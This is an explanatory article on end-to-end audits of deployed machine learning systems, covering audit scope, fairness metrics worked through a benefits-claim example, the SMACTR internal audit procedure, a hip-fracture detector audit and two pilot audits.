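# End-to-end audits of deployed machine learning systems

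## What an end-to-end audit examines

A machine learning system is software that learns from recorded examples how to score, rank or sort new cases. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or an inspection. In an audit, someone who did not build the system systematically checks it against stated claims, expectations or standards. An end-to-end audit examines the system's purpose, data and model, the rule that turns a score into a decision, the staff who act on that decision and the people it affects.

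The first part of that definition follows *Auditing AI*, a 2026 MIT Press book by eleven authors who write as the Marquand House Collective. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes the book's wording, "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. At a 2022 conference, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, director of the auditing firm Eticas, described how far an audit should reach. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* reports her view that the inquiry begins "from the moment that you choose the data" and continues until a person handles the algorithm's decision or the decision otherwise affects someone. She calls this approach socio-technical because data about people come out of social processes.

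A product team that tests its own fraud detector is checking its own work, usually against a specification it wrote itself. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts an evaluation as an audit only if the evaluators are separate from the engineers, name a specific target, measure it against stated expectations and aim at accountability. Unlike audits, impact assessments are often written before a system is in use, and often by the people who build or commission it, according to *Examining the Black Box* (Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, 2020), although that report also recognises studies of impact after deployment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) says an audit should end in a determination, such as pass or fail, and an assessment in an open-ended list of risks. That requirement suits audits of legal compliance,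 but much of the investigative work that people call auditing ends in findings without a verdict.

End-to-end auditing descends from field experiments and financial audits. From the 1960s, social scientists tested whether American employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. In a typical study, researchers send out identical job applications under different names. In a financial audit, the firm has to open its books. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI* (2026), describes an early case from software. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. According to HASTAC's review of *Auditing AI*, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, then testified that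 American had built the system to display its own flights preferentially. The Board eventually banned such preferential display.

Most AI evaluation still examines only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a survey in which over 57% of the measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where auditors have to test the whole system for system-level faults. It gives the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a warning. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after updated control software had gone into service without adequate review and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. An examiner who looked only at the software would have missed the lack of training. There is little experience with whole-system audits of AI, however. Of the 58 documents the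 paper reviews, about two-thirds propose an approach rather than apply an existing one.

### The links of the chain

Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores every claim on how likely it is to be faulty, and staff check the claims that score above a threshold. A real example is Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers' vacancies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the seven stages of that process using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022.

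An end-to-end audit examines a system's purpose, including what the office wants to achieve and whether a simpler method would do it. Auditors need the contract, the business case and some record of the alternatives that officials considered. *AI Auditing* (Galdón-Clavell, 2024), a checklist written for the European Data Protection Board, includes questions of this type. Suppose most faulty claims come from a confusing form, but the office has bought a tool for catching fraud. Even if the data is sound and the model is accurate, the office will investigate people whom a clearer form would have helped. One limitation, noted in the checklist, is that an audit starts from an existing system, so the method does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist.

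**Data and label.** The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, and it may differ from what the model's users care about. Auditors ask who decided each label and who is missing from the records. They need the training data, the rules that record-keepers followed and an outside source for comparison. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national model in Latin America that scores children for the risk that their rights are being violated. The auditors found that many children suffer severe violations without ever entering a separation programme, because of capacity limits or court decisions, or because the case never reaches the agency. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identification number and so are probably underrepresented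 in the data, and even a model that matched the records perfectly would reproduce these omissions.

**Model.** Auditors test how well the scores separate faulty claims from correct ones, whether that holds for every group, and which inputs drive the result. They need test cases that were not used in training and, at a minimum, a way to run them through the model. The typical fault is the proxy, an input that stands in for a characteristic the model does not receive, as language can for ethnicity. Scores can therefore differ by ethnicity even when the data has no column for it, and someone who inspects only the data may miss the disparity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Proroković, Persson and Snoek, 2025) examined risk scores that the Dutch education agency gave to students between 2012 and 2023. The audit covered more than 250,000 students and used a statistical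 tool that looks for disparities without demographic data. The tool detected a known gap between students with a non-European migration background and other students.

**Threshold.** Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which staff act. The right choice depends on how many checks staff can carry out and how much harm each kind of mistake does, neither of which is in the training data. Auditors therefore need the distribution of scores, the staffing numbers and a record of who chose the threshold and why. Even a model that ranks claims well can produce more false alarms than staff can handle if the threshold is too low.

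**Human use.** Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI told the 2022 conference that "most of the risk that we find" lies where the algorithm interacts with a person. An audit therefore examines, for example, whether an inspector treats a flag as a hint or as proof, and how often she overrules it. Auditors can learn this from interviews and from logs, if the logs exist. At Barcelona Activa, a single analyst turns each vacancy into search terms and later picks the shortlist by hand. Bias could enter at either step, and nobody could reconstruct it afterwards because the agency keeps no record of the analyst's reasoning.

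Auditors examine outcomes for both the people the system flagged and those it passed over. They look for appeals, repayments, hirings and complaints, and compare the people in the system with the population it is meant to serve. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what happens after a shortlist, but its records could still be compared with the city's labour force. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of that labour force, yet none appear in the records. Their complete absence looks more like the result of a filter or a gap in record-keeping than of chance, though the data cannot show which of the two it was. Error rates could not have revealed the absence because they cover only people in the records.

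**Later changes.** *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that the population shifts, users adapt to the system and people find new uses for it. Tests before release cannot capture these changes. The evidence for them comes from version histories, dated logs and repeated measurement. In Barcelona, the gap between men and women in shortlisting was 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked only at 2017 could have reached quite different conclusions about the same system from one who looked only at 2022.

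Some would have the audit start much earlier in the chain and end much later. In *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh discusses systems that generate text and images. His chain starts with the energy and water that training consumes, and with workers in Kenya who were paid between 1.30 and 2 dollars an hour to label violent and sexual material so that models would learn to avoid it. It ends with harms such as sexualised fake images of real women. Under the narrower definition, the benefits software could pass an audit however badly its supplier treated the people who prepared its data. The wider definition covers that treatment, but no single auditor has the skills or the access to examine the whole chain. Marsh accepts this and compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle that many groups assemble together.

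### One thousand benefit claims

Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims, of which 60 are faulty, and the software flags 100. Of those 100, 30 are faulty. The software has therefore flagged 70 sound claims, missed 30 faulty ones, and correctly left 870 unflagged.

| | Faulty | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

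The *base rate*, the share of claims that are faulty, is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The *selection rate*, the share of claims that the software flags, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The *precision*, the share of flagged claims that are faulty, is 30 in 100, or 30%. The *recall*, the share of faulty claims that the software flags, is 30 in 60, or 50%. The *false positive rate*, the share of correct claims that the software flags, is 70 in 940, or 7.4%.

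These rates can give different impressions of the same software. A supplier could advertise 90% accuracy because the software classifies 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, but software that never flagged anything would reach 94%. The supplier could also correctly say that fewer than 8% of honest claimants face a needless check, while a critic could correctly reply that 70% of the people flagged have done nothing wrong.

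Suppliers often quote another figure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a random faulty claim a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same when the office moves its threshold, even though recall and precision change. If the office lowered the threshold until it flagged 200 claims, it might catch 42 of the 60 faulty ones. Recall would rise to 70%, precision would fall to 21%, and 158 people with correct claims would face a check, up from 70.

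Auditors look for discrimination by comparing the same rates across groups. A common measure divides one group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group. American guidelines on employee selection from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, and auditors elsewhere have also used this benchmark. In Barcelona, the overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women's ratio was 0.786 for jobs in the middle of the salary range. Other comparisons use error rates. Measures of fairness can conflict when base rates differ between groups.

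All of these figures assume that the records correctly identify which claims are faulty. Suppose half the claims come from the north of the city and half from the south, and 50 claims in each half are actually faulty. In past years inspectors checked every northern claim but only one southern claim in five, and the office recorded every unchecked claim as correct. The records then contain 50 faulty claims from the north and 10 from the south, which gives the 60 in the table. A model trained on these records will learn to rate northern claims as more likely to be faulty, even though the true rate is the same in both halves.

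| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 500 |
| Truly faulty | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded as faulty | 50 | 10 |
| Flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged and recorded as faulty | 25 | 5 |

An auditor who works from the records sees that the software flags northerners four times as often as southerners, 16% against 4%. The difference appears justified because the recorded base rate of faults is five times as high in the north. The software also appears even-handed because it catches half the recorded faults in each district. The false positive rates, 12.2% in the north and 3.1% in the south, might prompt her to look further. But she cannot calculate from these records that the two districts have the same true rate of faults, or that the software catches at most 20 of the 50 faulty southern claims, even if all 20 of its southern flags are right. The overall figures are wrong too. There are 100 faulty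 claims, not the 60 recorded, and the software catches between 30% and 45% of them, depending on how many of the southern "false alarms" were real faults.

She would need more than the spreadsheet to find out. If she drew 100 southern claims at random and had new inspectors check every one, she could expect about ten faults where the records show two. She could also ask the old inspectors how they chose their cases, which might take an afternoon. If nobody does either, the problem is likely to grow, because the software sends inspectors north, they find faults there, and the office trains the next version on what they found.

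### The Eticas approach

Eticas built its method around this weakness. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdón-Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) compare the training data, the operational data the system produces in use, and reference data on the wider population, such as a census. Differences between the three point to where a bias may have entered.

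One of their invented cases shows why the third set matters. A company has a reputation for not hiring women, so only very strong women apply. The company knows its reputation and takes care to accept men and women at equal rates. A model trained on its hiring history learns to apply a higher standard to women, but it also accepts men and women at equal rates, so it passes any test of outputs. An auditor can discover that women are staying away only by comparing the applicants with the population. The ratio of selection rates misses the same problem. An employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants gets a perfect score of 1.

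The three authors also trained a model on a well-known 1994 US census dataset and ran several fairness tools over it. For ethnicity, one toolkit's demonstration gave opposite results on the same predictions. The difference between the groups' rates, about 7 percentage points, was within its limit, but the ratio, 1.56, was not. Eticas's own method found that white people and men were over-represented in the data, which none of the other tools reported. That finding deserves some caution because the reference figures came from the 2020 census, and the country had changed since 1994. The choice of reference population is also open to dispute. People who claim benefits are not a cross-section of the public, so a mismatch with the census would prove little about the software in the invented office. Eticas sells audits of this type, but its argument that labels need outside evidence still holds,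 as the two districts show.

### Auditors and access

Access to outside evidence depends on who the auditor is. In an internal audit, the auditors work for the organisation that builds or runs the system but are separate from the product team. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out one procedure for such audits, known as SMACTR. In an external audit, the auditors are outsiders, who may or may not have the organisation's cooperation. Internal auditors can usually see more than uninvited external auditors but are less free to embarrass the organisation. Birhane and her co-authors add that uninvited auditors risk retaliation from the companies they examine.

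Researchers disagree about whether a firm hired by the organisation it audits is an internal or external auditor. Birhane's group calls it internal because it has a contract with that organisation. Lam and colleagues, who work in or with a firm that sells audits, accept it as external if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. The disagreement matters whenever a law requires an "independent" audit and the audited company pays for it.

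Auditors can have three main kinds of access. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an audit. *White-box access* lets an auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal computations to trace which inputs drive a score or search systematically for failures. *Contextual access* covers training data, code, documents, logs and staff. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access and argue that it and white-box access allow far more scrutiny than queries alone, though how much each adds in a given case is an empirical question.

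The three do not form a hierarchy. An auditor with every parameter of the benefits model could still know nothing about how inspectors chose their cases, because white-box access typically excludes even the training data. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell had five years of operational records and a detailed map of the process, but TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, to her or to the agency using it. She could measure disparities at the end of the search but could not determine what in the software, if anything, produced them.

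A *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system on real people, may therefore be unable to examine what it has bought, but it has some leverage before it signs a contract. According to a speaker at the 2022 conference, the government of New South Wales wrote a disclosure requirement into its tenders after a supplier's intellectual property rights had kept Australian officials from inspecting a welfare decision.

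Even an auditor with full access can only supply information, which someone else has to act on. Accountability means having to answer for a system's behaviour to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court, a customer or an electorate. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that accountability is a relationship between parties, which audits alone do not create. Birhane and her co-authors reviewed 341 academic studies along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some of this work led to the outcomes its authors wanted.

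An organisation may commission a weak or narrow audit to make its system look better examined than it is, a practice known as audit-washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls on the audit industry to agree on goals and procedures as audits become part of the law.

Publicizing an audit's findings appears to help get problems fixed. *Gender Shades* tested three named companies' facial analysis software and found that it misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. When a follow-up study repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rates for that group had fallen by between 17.7% and 30.4%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's report. By contrast, the auditors of the Latin American child-welfare model delivered their report in March 2020 under a confidentiality agreement, and the institutions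 that had commissioned it never published it.

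## An internal audit procedure from Google researchers

In January 2020, nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented a procedure that companies can use to audit their own machine learning products before launch. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* calls the procedure SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is any document or record that the work produces.

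The nine researchers argue for internal audits because outsiders tend to examine a system after it has affected people, and often have only black-box access. Employees can start earlier, read the code and the training data, question the engineers, and advise the company to drop the product. The researchers describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think an industry that releases products so quickly needs to slow down.

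An auditor also needs a standard. SMACTR uses the company's own AI principles, which are short statements about fairness, privacy and similar values. At least 63 public and private initiatives had issued such statements by then, and critics had called them vague and toothless. SMACTR is meant to make them usable by having auditors ask how the product could violate each one. Ordinary quality control does not include this step, and would approve a power plant that runs reliably while it pollutes its surroundings. However, the audit will probably be lenient if the company's principles are undemanding.

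### Tools from older industries

Much of SMACTR comes from aerospace, medical devices and finance, which have had decades to develop their audit routines. Aerospace engineers use checklists so that nobody forgets to ask an awkward question. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* recommends open questions, such as how a team assessed a given risk, because people can tick yes-or-no boxes without thinking. Aerospace engineers also practise traceability, linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is harder in machine learning, because a team may not know where a large dataset came from and the numbers inside a model do not correspond to written requirements. SMACTR also takes failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace, where engineers list the ways a design could fail before they build it. The nine researchers knew of no earlier case of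 anyone using FMEA to look for ethical risks in a large AI product.

American law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of design and to keep to a stated intended use, which determines how strict the controls are. A tongue depressor is a device in the lowest risk class, while a similar stick in an ice lolly is not a device. Similarly, an image classifier used to detect tumours needs much closer control than one used to detect cats. Manufacturers keep this documentation in a design history file and update its risk assessment as new hazards appear. SMACTR adds an *algorithmic design history file*, which collects the development and audit documents so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions.

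The procedure borrows the principle of broad access from finance, where internal auditors can normally reach any record, person or outsourced operation they need. The profession's slow response to computers also serves as a warning. When firms began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual methods and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s the Equity Funding scandal and a new law on foreign bribery pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and it became more urgent for auditors to examine the systems themselves.

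Not all audit practices from aircraft and device manufacturing transfer to AI. Those manufacturers write down their requirements and then check the product against them, but AI teams often release a version and revise it repeatedly, so an auditor may find no written requirements to check the system against.

### From a client's request to a list of risks

The nine researchers illustrate the procedure with an invented software consultancy, Company X, whose five principles are transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. Company X has two clients. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. wants its photo booths to take the picture when the customer smiles. The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real systems that American child-welfare agencies have used.

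| Stage | Who does what | Documents | Decision they feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team states what it wants to build; auditors review the use | Product requirements and statement of principles (product team); ethical review and social impact assessment (auditors) | Which harms to look for |
| Mapping | Auditors interview staff and begin the FMEA | Stakeholder map, system map, interview transcripts, first FMEA | Which risks to test first |
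| Artifact collection | The product team hands over its records; auditors look for gaps | Model cards and datasheets (product team); audit checklist (auditors) | Whether testing can begin |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results and ethical risk chart (auditors) | How serious each risk is |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles and plan repairs with the engineers | Remediation plan (joint); design history file; summary report | Whether to launch, repair or abandon |

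During scoping, the auditors ask who the system will affect and look at what happened when others built something similar. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. An internal ethics board then reviews the project. The board should include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, since developers often cannot see their own assumptions. One suggested technique is for reviewers to write down a first judgement and then ask themselves whether they might regret it. The worst outcome the auditors foresee for the photo booth is an annoyed or excluded customer, while an error by the screening tool could leave a child in mortal danger or break up a family.

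Auditors begin the mapping stage by recording who worked on which part of the project, so that later investigators know whom to ask. They also interview the engineers, using methods borrowed from ethnography, to find choices that performance figures don't show. For instance, someone at Company X must decide whether it is worse for the screening tool to raise false alarms or to miss cases. Measurement can't settle that question, and an engineer may decide it without noticing by picking a metric.

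The team uses the interviews in the FMEA. For each step in the system's operation, it records what could go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be, then ranks the results. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* sorts risks only into high, middle and low. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts SMACTR for hospitals and describes a numerical ranking. The team scores each failure on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect before it does harm, then combines the scores, usually by multiplying them, into a *risk priority number*.

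The table below applies this to the child-abuse screening tool, with invented scores from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 means the failure could injure or kill someone. An occurrence of 4 means it happens several times a day, and a 1 means it happens at most once in six months. A detection score of 4 means staff would almost never notice the failure in time.

| Failure | Consequence | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
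|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score for a child in danger | Nobody visits | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| High score for a safe family | Needless investigation, possible separation | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| More flags than staff can read | Urgent cases wait | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| No score because of a missing record | Staff decide without the tool | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The detection column changes the ranking here. A caseworker who visits a safe family may well see that the score was wrong, but nobody visits the child with the low score. Without the column, the four products would be 8, 12, 9 and 6, and the case of the endangered child would fall from first place to third. If every failure were equally hard to notice, the column would multiply all the products by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

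Multiplying the scores also means that a failure that could kill someone once in six months (4 × 1) ranks the same as a trivial one that happens all day (1 × 4). The result helps a team decide what to look at first, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. They add that FMEA has known problems in clinical settings, where its results can be hard to reproduce and its lists incomplete.

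The analysis of the photo booth shows that waiting for a smile excludes some customers by design, however accurately the booth recognises smiles. Autistic people may express emotion differently, and some cultures expect a serious face in a formal photograph. A product team could easily overlook this problem.

### From documents to a verdict

In the third stage, the auditors check whether the documents they need exist. Several of the nine researchers had helped devise two of the document formats, the model card and the datasheet. A *model card* briefly describes how developers built a model, which uses they intend and how well it performs for different groups of people. A *datasheet* records who collected a dataset and how, whether it concerns people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. If documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them,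 or they can write them themselves.

Company X trains its smile detector on CelebA, a public set of 202,599 face images. According to the datasheet, women make up 58.1% of the faces and people up to the age of 45 make up 77.8%. For skin colour, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* gives 14.2% lighter and 85.8% darker, but these figures are reversed. The table in its source, *Diversity in Faces* by Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), lists 14.2% of CelebA's faces as darker and 85.8% as lighter. A team that relied on the reversed figures would look for more photographs of light-skinned people and make the imbalance worse. The error does no harm in an invented example, but it shows that an auditor has to compare a datasheet with its source, which SMACTR's checklist of required documents does not by itself ensure. Even the correct figures are approximate, since Merler and colleagues note that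 the datasets in their table define "darker" and "lighter" differently.

The auditors use the FMEA ranking to guide their testing, and they choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble. They give the photo booth images designed to confuse its detector. They run the screening tool on profiles of many different families and look for proxies for race or poverty. Software can help with parts of this work, though most toolkits address a single concern such as bias. The auditors then combine each failure's likelihood with its severity in an ethical risk chart. Both projects put the privacy principle at risk, because the screening tool handles children's records and the booth handles faces, which are biometric data. The booth also works less well for groups with few faces in the training set, which threatens the fairness principle.

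In the reflection stage, Company X reaches a different verdict for each client. The photo booth can go ahead if the engineers retrain the model on more varied faces, the booth asks customers to opt in, the automatic trigger stays off by default, and a notice explains how the company stores the pictures. Company X also decides to treat a smile as a pose that people like in photographs, not as a sign of their mood. Work on the screening tool may stall or end at this stage. Before continuing, the company would have to examine further whether the use is ethical at all and whether its team could make the fixes needed in such a risky setting.

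Testing contributes little to the second verdict. By the end of the mapping stage, the auditors had already recorded the main reason for caution, which is that errors in either direction can destroy a family. This supports starting an audit before anyone has spent much on a model. But both clients are fictional, and Company X faces no contract or deadline that might push it towards a different answer. The procedure also leaves the company to answer two hard questions: which products deserve an audit, and how nearly equal a model's performance across groups must be. Management receives the findings and makes the final decision.

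### A hip-fracture detector

Hospitals usually buy their AI systems, so they cannot retrain a model that fails. They can decide which patients it is used on, add a human check or switch it off. Liu and colleagues therefore give developers and users separate tasks at each stage. Scoping becomes narrower because medicine already has an ethical aim. The auditor writes down the system's intended use and its intended impact, such as faster surgery, and names any outcome that must never happen. After the audit, a hospital can set a "hard stop", a minimum performance level below which it withdraws the system at once.

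In the testing stage, an expert looks through the model's mistakes one by one for a common pattern, then measures performance in subgroups, including subgroups that nobody had labelled before. One example is a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest x-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it performed worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

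Liu and colleagues think an auditor can get most of the benefit by running new cases through the model, and they give access to the full training data a low priority if there is a good datasheet. Casper and colleagues think running cases through the model is not enough. The setting may explain part of the difference, because a hospital has a steady supply of x-rays and eventually the correct diagnoses, and few outside auditors of other systems have comparable data.

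*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) applies a modified version of SMACTR to a model that finds fractures near the top of the thigh bone. Doctors miss up to a tenth of these fractures on the first x-ray, and delay can worsen the outcome for elderly patients. The paper also compares the model with radiologists and tests it on images from another hospital.

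The researchers trained the model on 45,786 hip images taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia between 2005 and 2015, of which 4,861 showed a fracture. They then tested it on 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from patients whose images were not in the training data. Five radiologists read the same images on diagnostic-quality screens. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. The model detected 95.5% of the fractures and correctly identified 99.5% of the unfractured hips, compared with 94.5% and 97.5% for the best radiologist.

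One scoring choice made the model look better relative to the radiologists. Readers could answer that a hip was definitely fractured, probably fractured, probably sound or sound, and only the first answer counted as finding a fracture. When the researchers also counted doubtful answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, very close to the model's. The researchers say that doubtful readings lead to further scans in practice, and that sparing patients those scans was part of the purpose. The radiologists also worked without the patients' clinical details, which they would normally have.

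The second test used 81 images from Stanford University's hospital in California. The AUC barely changed, at 0.980. The researchers had set the threshold at 0.62, which they chose on the development data to match the most sensitive human reader (Oakden-Rayner, 2022, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*). At that threshold, the model missed a quarter of the fractures in the Stanford images.

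| | Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.62 | Stanford, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractured / sound hips | 200 / 200 | 40 / 41 | 40 / 41 |
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity (share of fractures caught) | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity (share of sound hips cleared) | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

About 140 of every 1,000 hips in Adelaide's emergency patients had a fracture. In a hospital with the same mix of patients, the system would miss about 6 of those 140 fractures at its Adelaide sensitivity and about 35 at its Stanford sensitivity. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that this drop in sensitivity would make the system clinically unusable in the new hospital until someone found a new threshold there. They found a threshold that worked, but only after seeing the Stanford results, and it was thousands of times lower than the original.

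In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner writes that the team had no reasonable explanation and that a model with a stable AUC ought to have fairly stable error rates too. But a stable AUC doesn't guarantee this, because AUC reflects only how the model ranks the images. If every Stanford image received a much lower score than a similar Adelaide image, fractures could still rank above sound hips while many of them fell below 0.62. The study doesn't explain why the scores fell so far. A hospital that bought the model because of its AUC would have had no warning of the drop.

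The audit itself found a different problem. A radiologist examined all ten errors from the Adelaide test, nine missed fractures and one false alarm, and noticed that abnormal bones appeared repeatedly. The researchers then reviewed the 400 images and labelled every hip with severe deformity or with changes from Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. They found six, and the model had got three of them wrong, compared with an error rate of 2.5% on the whole set. With so few cases, the true error rate for abnormal bones could lie anywhere between about 12% and 88%, so the finding is a reason to collect more such images but does not establish how badly the model performs on them. The researchers acknowledge this, since this kind of search is meant to discover possible failures.

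One of the missed fractures was so badly displaced that a human reader would have spotted it easily. The subgroup results had not revealed this problem, because the AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was a perfect 1.000. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the model highlighted the inner edge of the bone and little of the outer edge, where the break was plain. The model may have mistaken the displaced pieces for an intact curve, but this is a guess from one image, and such heat maps are unreliable.

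The audit also could not examine differences by race or ethnicity, because the hospital data recorded neither. The researchers had excluded hips with metal implants, 18,981 of the 69,344 they started with, so more than a quarter of the hips would need to be diagnosed another way. No doctor had yet used the model on patients, so the audit could only anticipate how staff would respond to it. Liu and colleagues report that the audit recommended monitoring deformed hips more closely and, if the problem proved real, excluding them from the model's intended use, though these remedies were still only plans. They point out that such exclusions can leave some patients with worse care than others. The research team intended to run a randomised trial next.

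### Two pilot audits

The auditors in the hip study had a finished model, its test data and access to the people who made it. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, tested a related procedure on two industrial and research projects where much of this was missing. The group came from Volkswagen's machine learning laboratory and several German research institutions. They call SMACTR a major contribution but doubt whether checking a product against its maker's own principles can show if the product is ethical. They took their questions from a European Commission checklist and their three phases (planning, fieldwork and reporting) from the auditing of ordinary information systems. The auditors first map the system's life cycle and then mark the parts they examined, so readers can see how much of the system the audit covered.

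One pilot concerned an industrial supplier's software for calibrating a safety component that moves heavy objects. The software ranks possible settings, and an engineer picks one and applies it by hand. The system was almost ready for the market, and the auditors could no longer obtain the data and all the models from its development. In their map, they marked the model's specification, training, validation and quality assessment as "not known". They still found a weakness in the part of the process where engineers use the software. The screen did not show how uncertain a recommendation was, and nobody logged which setting the engineers chose, so the supplier could not tell whether they were exercising judgement or just accepting the top recommendation.

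The auditors proposed that the supplier shuffle the list in a trial run to see whether engineers still chose the top entry when a better one stood further down. They also asked for written limits on acceptable performance. *Pragmatic auditing* does not report whether the supplier did either. It is also unclear how much danger the system posed, because the main text calls the equipment safety-relevant while the appendix describes the setting as not safety-critical.

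The other pilot looked at GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people at home and can guide them through rehabilitation exercises. The auditors examined its vision system, which watches the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. The audit came too early, because the project was still at the research stage and there was not yet enough documentation of data or models to audit. It mostly produced a list of things to record from then on, along with a request that the project show how it complies with data protection law. The auditors postponed questions of fairness to a later round, but the concern about smiles from SMACTR's mapping stage applies more strongly here, because a patient whose face shows pain in an unusual way could be hurt.

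Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that some systems cannot be audited and that auditors should check whether a system can be before they plan anything. They recommend starting early and returning often, since reconstructing records at the end takes far more work. For high-risk products, they suggest that auditors work alongside the developers throughout. That would prevent records from being lost, but it would also bring the auditors closer to the people they are supposed to check.

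### Auditors on the payroll

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* concedes that internal auditors share their employer's interests, that independence is hard to maintain and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Benbouzid and colleagues also see a conflict of interest in making weaknesses visible. One safeguard in SMACTR is its fixed procedure. Research on tax audits suggests that companies are more willing to accept the results when auditors follow a set method. A fixed procedure helps prevent arbitrary judgements, but it does not protect an auditor whose finding would delay a profitable launch. Another suggested safeguard, that auditors be mindful of their own biases and the company's, relies on auditors to police themselves.

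The main reply is that internal audits are meant to complement external ones. They leave a "transparency trail" of documents that outsiders can use, including material that outsiders could not get by querying the finished product. The researchers note that internal audits have helped control risk in aviation, food and pharmaceuticals as one layer in a larger system of required checks.

The hip study partly supports this reply. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues built the model, and Oakden-Rayner also carried out the audit. Under a strict definition, which requires the auditor to be separate from the engineers, the study would not count as an audit. They still published the finding that their system would be unusable at Stanford, and put the complete failure analysis in an appendix that anyone can read. But they were mostly academics, with no funding for the study and no competing interests. A company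 with a product to sell has more to lose by publishing such findings, whether its own staff do the audit or it pays outsiders to do it, as the hiring firm Pymetrics did.

The reply also depends on outsiders seeing the documents. A medical device maker keeps a design history file because the law requires it. SMACTR's version exists only if a company chooses to create one, and the procedure doesn't require the company to show it to a regulator, a client or the public. Company X could turn down the child-abuse screening tool for excellent reasons and keep them private. The client could then take the same request to another consultancy, which would never learn of those reasons.

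## A study of 390 audit tools and the people who use them

Auditors who follow a procedure such as SMACTR still need a way to collect data, software to calculate error rates and a format for the report. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued the available tools and asked auditors whether they help. They define a tool as any software, service, framework or other artifact that people use to conduct an audit, so both statements of principles and code libraries count. Raji, one of the five researchers, also co-wrote the SMACTR procedure.

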